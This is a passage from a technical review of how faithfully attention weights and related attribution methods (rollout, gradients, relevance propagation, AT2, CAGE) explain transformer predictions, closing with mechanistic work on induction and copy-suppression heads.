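In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement in DistilBERT. They trained three copies of the model for each of five tasks and explained 500 predictions per copy. They used attention rollout instead of raw weights because the layers mix information between positions. They compared rollout with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces how activations differ from those for a blank input) and two approximations of Shapley values. The table gives the average Kendall's τ for some pairs of methods.

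| Task | Rollout and LIME | Rollout and integrated gradients | Rollout and DeepLIFT | LIME and integrated gradients | LIME and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Sentences from reviews (SST-2) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
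| Inference (SNLI) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Rollout agrees poorly with every other method, but the others agree no better with one another. Even the two approximations of Shapley values had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 with each other. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reported an average τ of 0.17 between attention and the other methods and 0.11 among those methods, excluding pairs with similar algorithms. On the same film reviews, LIME and integrated gradients had a τ of 0.65 for an LSTM, so the methods disagree much more on the transformer.

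Low agreement is thus weak evidence against attention in transformers, because a perfectly faithful ranking could not agree with all of these methods at once. The correlation can also be low when the methods highlight the same word. In one SST-2 sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. Some tasks may not have a single correct ranking. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is hard to say which is more important.

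High agreement between attention and another explanation method also proves little. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT for explanations of news summaries, but the two methods could both be right or both be wrong in the same way.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Deleting words tests the weights without relying on another explanation method. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) put an additional attention layer on top of BERT and classified reviews, tweets, news and medical records. Deleting the token with the largest weight changed the predicted label for only 4.8 per cent of texts, compared with 8.0 per cent for a network that processes each word separately. With BERT, the label changed only after they had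 deleted an average of 59 per cent of the tokens in order of weight.

Averaged over the five datasets and two kinds of attention layer, their results for BERT are 44 per cent for leave-one-out scores, 55 for integrated gradients and 73 for gradient × input. Attention was therefore slightly worse than integrated gradients but clearly better than gradient × input, one of the alternatives Bastings and Filippova had offered. Leave-one-out had an advantage because it ranks words by the effect of the operation used in the test. These results concern the added layer, not BERT's own heads.

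Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that deletion tests, like all ablation, have a weakness: texts with missing words are unlike the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effect of a specified change to the input and that the change itself be valid. Blanking a word is valid only if the model was trained on texts with blanks. BERT was, at least with its own mask token, but an ordinary decoder such as Llama is trained on complete text.

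### Controlling how much text is left

Zhao and Shan proposed gentler tests in 2024 that blank words at random according to their scores, instead of deleting the top-ranked words. If word i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps its input vector with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The comprehensiveness test keeps the vector with probability 1 − sᵢ, so it mostly removes high-scoring words. Both tests measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when the whole text is blank.

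Huang and Chan found that methods do better on these tests if they give high scores in general. In the sufficiency test on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, using random scores left an average of 80 tokens in place, while using attention from the last layer left 17. The test result was 0.132 for random scores and 0.052 for attention, and no established method did better than 0.089. Random scores contain no information about the model, so they can only have done better because more text was left in place.

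Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share π of the words. It raises all of a method's scores to a power p, chosen so that

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose three words have scores of 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. The test would keep 0.83 words on average. To keep half of them, p must be 0.5, which turns the scores into 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and keeps 1.5 words on average. The ranking stays the same. In the comprehensiveness test, π is the share removed. Huang and Chan repeated both tests for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaged 15 random samples each time, and reported the area under the resulting curve.

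### Results for Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested the methods on sentiment classification, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about stories, and biography writing. The table gives average scores over five datasets for three of the methods. Higher scores are better.

| Model and test | Last-layer attention | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
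| Llama-3.1-8B, sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Mistral-7B, comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Mistral-7B, sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.372 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.510 |

Attention always beats random scores on sufficiency, and in the largest model it also beats gradient × input on both tests. In the smaller Llama, attention does slightly worse than random scores on comprehensiveness.

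That last result comes entirely from BoolQ, where attention scored 1.57, random 1.89 and gradient × input 2.20. A score above 1 means that a partly blanked text changed the model's probabilities more than a completely blank one did, which is hard to explain as lost evidence. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.57 for attention, 0.55 for gradient × input and 0.50 for random. Mistral's results on SST-2 were also odd, with random scores doing best of all the methods on comprehensiveness. Controlling the amount of text removes one bias, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the inputs are still unnatural. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5.

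They also deleted words outright, 5 per cent at a time, and measured how readily the predicted label changed. Higher is again better.

| Dataset | Llama-8B: attention | Llama-8B: gradient × input | Llama-8B: random | Mistral: attention | Mistral: gradient × input | Mistral: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.189 |
| SST-2 | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.287 | 0.355 | 0.284 | 0.290 |
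| BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.234 |

For sentiment, attention picks out words whose deletion affects the prediction, and does so better than gradient × input. For questions about a passage, gradient × input is better, and attention in Llama is barely better than chance. Averaged over the three datasets, attention had the best result of any method for Mistral. This is much better than its reputation suggests, but tests on film reviews alone would overstate how well it works on BoolQ.

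Blanking a word can affect the output both by removing the word's content and by changing where the heads attend. To separate these effects, Huang and Chan reran the tests with the attention weights from the original text held fixed. Several saliency methods then did better than raw attention, though often by small margins. On sufficiency for the smaller Llama, attention scored 0.569, gradient × input 0.582 and random 0.482. Huang and Chan concluded that some words with large weights have little effect on the output.

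*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also tests averaged attention. It masks the top-ranked tokens to compare last-layer attention, mean attention and rollout with several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. All of these methods, including mean attention, did much worse on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment, than on short factual prompts, and the paper's own propagation method kept a large lead.

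### What people make of the maps

Neely and colleagues suggest testing several explanation methods and asking people whether the results match their intuition for the task. Some researchers had already compared attention with human judgment, and Bibal and colleagues describe two such studies. In one, by Vashishth and colleagues, people rated whether the three words with the most attention were relevant, and their ratings agreed closely with one another (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8). In the other, by Sen and colleagues, annotators highlighted the important words themselves, and the attention of recurrent networks matched their choices fairly well, especially for words on which the annotators agreed.

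Eye tracking lets researchers compare a model's attention with people's without relying on anyone's stated opinion. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Sood and colleagues compared people's eye movements during question answering with the attention of an LSTM, a convolutional network and XLNet, a pretrained transformer. Human and machine attention were more alike on easier questions. The LSTM and the convolutional network performed worse when their attention differed more from people's, but XLNet did not. A transformer can therefore answer well while attending to a text quite differently from a human reader.

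These studies measure only plausibility. If a model labels a review as positive because of its length or a director's name, a map that highlights "superb" will still score higher than a faithful one. Comparisons with eye movements have the same limitation, since eye movements show how a person reads the passage, not how the model reached its answer.

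## Can attention be combined with other signals to give a better attribution?

An attention weight is never negative, so an attention map cannot show that a word counted against the output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model labels the review as negative, so "good service" counted against the label and "horrible garbage" counted for it, but a heat map can only colour both as important. The map is also the same whichever label it is meant to explain. A gradient has a sign and depends on the chosen output, so researchers have tried multiplying attention weights by gradients.

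### Attention times gradient

The gradient of an output score with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score would rise if that weight grew slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates what the weight contributes. In the one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues studied, the output is Σₜ αₜ (θ · vₜ), so the gradient with respect to αₜ is θ · vₜ, the factor that the attention map omits. In the earlier example of a long review, "the" had the largest weight (0.05), followed by "dull" (0.03) and "fun" (0.02). The products are 0, −0.09 and 0.04, so "dull" has the strongest effect, and it is negative. For the opposite label, the signs flip.

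In a deep model, the gradient covers everything between the weight and the output, including the value vector, the later layers and the classifier. It does not cover the mixing in earlier layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, therefore combined the product with a form of attention rollout. For each layer, they compute

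Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

Here A is the attention map of one head, and ∇A is the table of gradients of the chosen output with respect to that head's attention weights. The plus sign sets negative entries to zero. R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn. The start token's row of the final R gives a score for every word. Since R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, this is rollout with a different table in place of the averaged map. Rollout counts all heads equally, but in this method a head whose weights do not affect the output adds nothing.

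The table uses invented numbers for one layer with two heads. The gradients are for the label "positive", and the gradients for "negative" have the opposite sign.

| | superb | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Head A: weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head A: gradient | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Head B: weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Head B: gradient | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Average weight | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Score for "positive" | 0.15 | 0 |
| Score for "negative" | 0.01 | 0.245 |

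The two labels now have different maps. But because negative values are clipped to zero, neither map shows which words counted against its label, so a reader has to draw both. Clipping before averaging can also hide a cancellation. If one head raises the score for "positive" by 0.3 through some word and another lowers it by 0.3, the word has no net effect, but its average after clipping is 0.15. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for adding up contributions that should cancel, and their own method does not entirely avoid this.

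They tested the method on an image classifier by erasing the highest-ranked pixels first and averaging the remaining accuracy, so a lower score is better. Raw attention from the last layer scored 24.0, rollout 20.1 and their method 17.3. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) lists several later transformer methods that also use gradients.

### Starting from zero attention

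Integrated gradients avoids the limits of a single gradient by moving from a blank input to the real one. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied the same idea to attention weights:

Attr(A) = (A / m) ⊙ Σₖ ∂F((k/m) A) / ∂A

F is the model's output for the chosen label, treated as a function of all the attention weights in one layer. The sum runs from k = 1 to m, so the weights grow from almost zero to their real values. The scores keep their signs. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps, which took about a second for a text of 128 tokens.

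In one of their examples, BERT correctly labelled a pair of sentences as a contradiction. In the head they show, the separator tokens have large attention weights but low attribution scores, which fits the finding that separators have short value vectors. The highest scores connect "don't" in one sentence with "I know" in the other, which looks sensible. They also tested whether such connections matter by taking high-scoring word patterns from some texts and inserting them into others. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding a single pattern to the first sentence lowered accuracy from 82.87 to 0.8 per cent. The high-scoring patterns therefore strongly affect the model, although this does not establish that every map is faithful.

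They also used the scores to choose which heads to remove from BERT. With only 10 per cent of the heads left, accuracy on natural language inference was about 60 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent when the heads were chosen by the gradient-based ranking of Michel and colleagues. The most important heads were similar across three tasks that compare two sentences, but different for sentiment classification.

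*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that setting a layer's attention to zero is not a neutral starting point, because the residual connections and the other layers still process the text. With enough steps, the scores in a layer sum to the difference between the real output and the output at this starting point. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.9 for two reviews, and setting the attention of layer 5 to zero lowers it to 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The scores then sum to 0.1 in the first map and 0.6 in the second, so a score of 0.05 in one is not comparable to a score of 0.05 in the other. The scores can still rank the connections within one map.

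### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used to divide an output score among attention heads, can continue backwards to the input words. If a unit i computes the sum zᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ wⱼᵢ, the basic rule passes its relevance Rᵢ down in proportion to what each input added:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼ wⱼᵢ / zᵢ) Rᵢ

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so in principle the scores of the words sum to the output score.

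This rule has problems in two places in a transformer. At a residual connection, two large numbers may nearly cancel. For example, if 101 and −100 are added and their sum has a relevance of 1, the rule assigns them relevances of 101 and −100. The total is correct, but the individual scores are too large to be useful. In an attention head, each weight multiplies a value vector, and the rule assigns the full relevance of the result to the weights and again to the values, which doubles the total.

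Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had dealt with both problems by rescaling. Their formula turns the 101 and −100 of the example into 0.502 and 0.498, which are manageable, but the part that opposed the result now appears to support it. They multiplied the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient and combined the layers as in their later method. With BERT on film reviews, the method's top-ranked words were a closer match to the passages people had marked than those from raw attention or rollout, which is evidence of plausibility.

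On the image test, this more complicated version scored 17.0, hardly better than the 17.3 of the 2021 version, which replaces the relevance with the attention weight. Chefer and colleagues concluded that relevance propagation, which requires rewriting every layer of the network, was unnecessary here. Most of the improvement over raw attention did not depend on tracing through the layers either, since using the relevance and gradients of the last layer alone scored 18.0.

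Later work tried to fix the propagation rules. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that gradient × input also fails to preserve total relevance in attention heads, so an explanation can give some heads too much credit and others too little. It proposes a rule that preserves the total. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers did not propagate relevance through the feed-forward layers.

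AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends relevance propagation to the softmax. It can therefore include a word's effect on the attention weights, which methods such as DecompX leave out because they treat the weights as fixed. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of this approach that multiplies each input by a modified gradient. It modifies the gradient using local rules for the non-linear functions, attention and normalisation, so the calculation takes one backward pass.

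### Does the score have the right sign?

Most tests of an attribution ask whether removing the highlighted words changes the output, but not in which direction. Liu and colleagues added a check of the direction. Take the word x* with the largest score w(x*), ignoring its sign, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its predicted label:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

A positive ΔC means that the word supported the label. Liu and colleagues count a violation when w(x*) and ΔC have opposite signs. Raw attention scores are all positive, so for them a violation means that the model became more confident without the most highlighted word. The team removed words by deleting them, blocking attention to them or replacing them with a mask token, and averaged the results across the three methods.

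The transformers in this test were VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images, so some of their input tokens are regions of a picture instead of words. The other models were recurrent and convolutional networks with attention and two older systems for answering questions about images. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Method | Other attention models | Transformers |
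|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Gradient × input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Rollout | – | 43.4 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers (Chefer 2020) | – | 26.5 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers (Chefer 2021) | – | 21.2 |

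In transformers, raw attention and rollout were barely better than random scores. Gradient × input was worse than random even though its scores are signed, so signed scores do not help if the sign is often wrong. The best method has no negative scores in its final map. It avoids most violations by discarding weights with negative gradients, which makes its highest-ranked word more likely to support the label.

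Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign of the gradient, but their comparison suggests that its size matters at least as much. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had 31 per cent violations. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 16 per cent, and multiplying it by only the size reduced it to 15 per cent. On news topics, the sign alone gave 18 per cent violations and the size alone gave 7 per cent. Multiplying attention by the full gradient gave 2 per cent on Yelp reviews and 3 per cent on news topics.

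The test is strict because it counts even a tiny rise in confidence as a violation. In a review that repeats its praise, removing one word may hardly change the confidence, and the direction of any change may be due to chance. The test is also lenient, since it checks only one word per text. Comprehensiveness scores on the same transformers also support the ranking, with 0.318 for the best method, 0.136 for raw attention, 0.120 for integrated gradients and 0.028 for random scores.

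### Learning which heads to use

Gradients show which heads matter for one output, but they need a backward pass for each explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn once which heads are informative and then use only those heads' attention weights. To explain a sentence that a language model has written, their method, AT2, scores the tokens or sentences in the model's input, which they call sources.

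They start from an older method that uses no attention. Like LIME, it removes random parts of the text and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula has one coefficient per source and predicts how likely the model still is to write the same sentence. But it must be fitted again for every sentence, which takes at least 32 runs of the model.

AT2 fits one coefficient per attention head, and the coefficients stay the same for every text. The score of a source s is

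τ(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Attnₗₕ(s)

where Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the sentence under explanation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 coefficients θₗₕ to learn.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 ablations of each. In each ablation, every source had a 50 per cent chance of being removed, by blocking attention to its tokens in all layers and heads. They adjusted the coefficients to maximise the correlation between the total score of the remaining sources and the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), of the original sentence's probability p. All coefficients started out equal, which is the same as averaging the maps, so any improvement over averaging comes from the ablations.

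In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, is given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. Its first sentence gives the answer, 21 yards, and its second says that he made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model writes the second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 attends strongly to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attend to parts of the report that seem unrelated. Averaging attention over all heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

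The coefficients can correct this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives "27" a weight of 0.30 and "Chargers", a team name, 0.02, while another gives them 0.01 and 0.60. Averaging the heads ranks "Chargers" first, with 0.31 against 0.155 for "27". Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.05 for the two heads reverse the order, giving "27" a score of 0.27 and "Chargers" 0.05. For the real answer, AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the field goals, as did the linear formula fitted to 256 ablations of this one text. AT2 had learned its coefficients from a general collection of instructions and answers, not from football reports.

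### Two measures of success

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two measures. The top-k drop is

log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without the k highest-scoring sources)

where X is the input and Y the sentence under explanation. If the probability of Y falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is log 8, or about 2.1. It is similar to comprehensiveness, but it only tests whether the top of the ranking is right.

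The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. It removes random sets of sources, adds up the scores of those that remain, and calculates the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of Y. For example, if three sources have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the second leaves a sum of 0.7.

| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
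| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.8 rather than 1 because the sums put the ablations in the two middle rows in the wrong order.

AT2 was tested with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples per dataset. It was also used to trace the final answers of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 back to the model's written reasoning. AT2 did consistently better than averaged attention or the size of each token's gradient, and about as well as fitting a formula to many ablations of each text. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did very badly. Its heads with large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, which may be why averaging over all layers hides their information. In the other two models, these heads are spread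 more evenly across the layers.

Once AT2's coefficients are trained, an explanation takes less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass, including the time to recompute the attention weights, which FlashAttention does not store. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, so AT2 uses less compute overall than running 32 ablations per sentence after about 2,000 explained sentences.

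AT2 scores can also help improve a model's answers. Using a dataset where each question comes with several passages and only two are relevant, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the passages with low AT2 scores and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when they chose which passages to keep by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question.

### What the coefficients do not fix

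The success of AT2 is good evidence that attention weights contain usable information about what an output depends on. It does not show that ordinary heat maps are reliable explanations, because finding out which heads carry that information takes thousands of ablations. A large coefficient means that a head's attention predicts the effect of removing a source, but the head may not cause that effect. It could attend to the right tokens while other heads pass on those tokens' content, as Maka and colleagues suspected of some heads in translation.

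AT2 also leaves one of the original gaps open. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model uses attention to predict the probabilities of all possible next words. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to words relevant to both, and the weights are the same whichever word it writes. AT2 therefore cannot separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog", whereas a gradient can. The researchers also note that AT2 adds its scores together, so it cannot represent interactions between parts of the input. For example, when either of two sentences is enough for an answer, no pair of fixed scores can show that removing one has no effect but removing both has a large one.

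The comparison with gradients is less conclusive than the one with averaged attention. AT2 learns from random ablations and both measures use ablations, so they favor AT2 much as deletion tests favor leave-one-out scores. The gradient baseline was also simple, since it neither multiplied gradients by the input nor integrated them.

### Answers that depend on earlier sentences

Language models often write several sentences of reasoning before the answer. A fact from the prompt may then reach the answer only through an intermediate sentence, and the attribution from answer to prompt misses it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with CAGE, which builds a graph of how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences. (The feature-level attribution graphs used to study a model's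 internal computation are a different method.)

CAGE can use scores from any attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated sentence's scores sum to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence along all routes is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

This resembles rollout, but it follows influence between sentences instead of between layers. Suppose the first generated sentence depends on prompt sentences 1 and 2 with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The answer depends directly on the two prompt sentences with shares of 0.1 and 0.3, and on the first generated sentence with a share of 0.6. The direct scores rank prompt sentence 2 higher. CAGE gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for prompt sentence 1 and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for prompt sentence 2.

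Walker and Ewetz removed the prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE improved on the direct scores in every comparison they ran, by 11 per cent on average in two datasets and 16 per cent in a third. It again discards the sign, because negative shares made the totals unstable.

### Attention compared with gradients and ablation

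The table compares the underlying methods in the same experiments by the area under the deletion curve with CAGE, where lower is better. MorehopQA has questions that require several steps, Math has word problems, and in Facts the model repeats some of the statements in the prompt. ReAGent is an ablation method that replaces words with plausible alternatives, while plain ablation replaces whole sentences with end-of-text tokens.

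| Model and dataset | Integrated gradients | Attention × integrated gradients | ReAGent | Plain ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MorehopQA | 0.412 | 0.418 | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.412 | 0.409 | 0.218 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3 8B, Facts | 0.290 | 0.293 | 0.220 | 0.227 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MorehopQA | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.233 | 0.230 |
| Qwen 3 8B, Math | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.154 |
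| Qwen 3 8B, Facts | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.160 | 0.159 |

Multiplying integrated gradients by attention did not help in five of the six cases and barely helped in the sixth. This product differs from the one Hao and colleagues use because its gradients are taken with respect to the input words, not the attention weights. Both ablation methods did much better. Plain ablation has an advantage because the test removes sentences in the same way, but ReAGent replaces text differently and did about as well. Walker and Ewetz did not include methods like AT2 in their comparison.

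Ablation can also be applied to the attention itself. Deiseroth and colleagues weaken a token by multiplying its attention scores by 0.1 before the softmax. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", this method identified "burgers" as the most important word for the continuation "fries". It needs one forward pass per token but avoids the extra memory that a backward pass requires. However, if a score is negative, multiplying it by 0.1 brings it closer to zero and can increase the attention to that token. A variant suppresses tokens with similar vectors together, so that the model cannot recover repeated information from another token.

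Learning from interventions has also worked for attributing outputs to parts of a model. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a ranking of components such as heads and feed-forward layers. It repeatedly keeps a random number of the highest-ranked components and replaces the activity of the rest with activity from another input. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, and the next best method scored 1.95. It also beat integrated gradients and AttnLRP in the paper's own tests. The method ranks components, not input words, so these results do not show which method gives the best word scores.

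Ablation is the safer choice for explaining a single important output, because it measures the effect directly and the amount of computation hardly matters. Attention is most useful when someone needs to explain thousands of outputs from the same model and can calibrate the heads first.

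## Why does a head attend where it does?

AT2 can trace a sentence about field goals back to three numbers in a football report because certain heads attend to those numbers. Neither AT2 nor an attention map shows why the heads attend there or what information they pass on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, study these two questions separately.

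### Two circuits in one head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, grouped the four matrices of a head into two pairs:

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼᵀ / √dₖ

contributionᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ xⱼ (W_V W_O)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the hidden states at two positions. W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the queries, keys and values, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_V W_O is the output-value circuit, which determines what an attended position adds. The circuits share no matrix, so a head can select a position based on one property and pass on another. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token selects it by position but can pass on which word it is.

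Elhage and colleagues studied models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In a one-layer model, they could multiply out the matrices and list what a head does for every combination of tokens. These lists explain some odd errors. For example, a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". This is because both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the information passed on from "keep" does not depend on which word attends to it. An attention map would show "in" attending to "keep", which looks sensible, and would not reveal the error.

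### An induction head, step by step

With two layers, the output of one head can change the query, key or value of a later head. In small models, Elhage and colleagues found that this mostly serves to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the likely next word is "Sally":

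1. In the first layer, a head at "Sally" attends to the previous token and adds information about "Aunt" to the hidden state at "Sally".
2. In the second layer, the key at "Sally" therefore encodes that the preceding word was "Aunt".
3. The query at the second "Aunt" matches keys that encode a preceding "Aunt", so "Sally" gets a high score.
4. The output-value circuit copies "Sally", which makes it more likely as the next word.

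The second head's map shows only a large weight from "Aunt" to "Sally". A head that attends to any recent name could produce the same weight, as could one that links words for relatives with names. To rule out such explanations, Elhage and colleagues used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that neither grammar nor meaning could guide attention. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the previous copy of the current token. When the current token has no earlier copy, these heads attend to the start token and do nothing, as heads with attention sinks do.

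### Attending to a word makes it less likely

A large weight can also mean that a head is lowering the probability of the word it attends to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe such a head in GPT-2 Small (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head attends from "and" to "love" and makes "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war". A heat map would highlight "love", and most readers would assume it supported the prediction.

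The head's weights show that this behaviour is general. McDougall and colleagues calculated the effect of the head attending to each token in the vocabulary, and for 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. They also built a query from each token as a prediction, and for 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best-matching key was that of the same token. The head therefore attends from "and" to "love" mainly because of the prediction already present at that position, rather than the word "and" itself. The row label shows only the word.

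To find out how much of the head this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression and measured the change in the model's predictions:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect removed)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones. On ordinary web text the share was 76.9 per cent, which is an unusually complete account of a head. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had noticed only that such heads favoured the wrong answer. But McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and their calculation for the whole vocabulary uses simplified queries and keys.

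### What frozen maps leave out

Describing a large model head by head is difficult because a hidden state holds many kinds of information at once. Many researchers therefore break hidden states down into features. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that is active when the text has some property, such as naming a relative. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of features and approximately rebuilds each hidden state from the few that are active.

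In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another and the output for a given prompt. They extracted the features with transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates the feed-forward layers. They froze the attention weights at the values the model had computed so that the influences could be summed. The graph therefore shows what information the heads move from one position to another, but not why they move it.

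For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, connected "Sally" in the text directly to the prediction "Sally". This is true but unhelpful because it omits the match with "Aunt" that makes induction work. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but not to anything that distinguished 1945 from the other years. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that their graphs were of little use when the main step was choosing where to attend.

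### Scores as sums of feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with query-key attributions. The score before the softmax multiplies one hidden state by another. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ gₘₙ + terms for biases and errors

gₘₙ = uₘ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) uₙᵀ / √dₖ

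Here aₘ is the activity of feature m at the attending position, bₙ is the activity of feature n at the attended position, and uₘ and uₙ are the features' directions. The number gₘₙ measures how well the features match in this head. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same formula and points out that gₘₙ depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any text. If 100 features are active at each position, one score has 10,000 such terms, and Kamath and colleagues list them by size.

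The table applies the formula to attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", with invented features and numbers.

| Feature at "Aunt" (activity) | Feature at "Sally" (activity) | Match g | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| title before a name (2) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| title before a name (2) | any person's name (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| sad mood (1) | any person's name (1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
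| sad mood (1) | name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0 | 0 |

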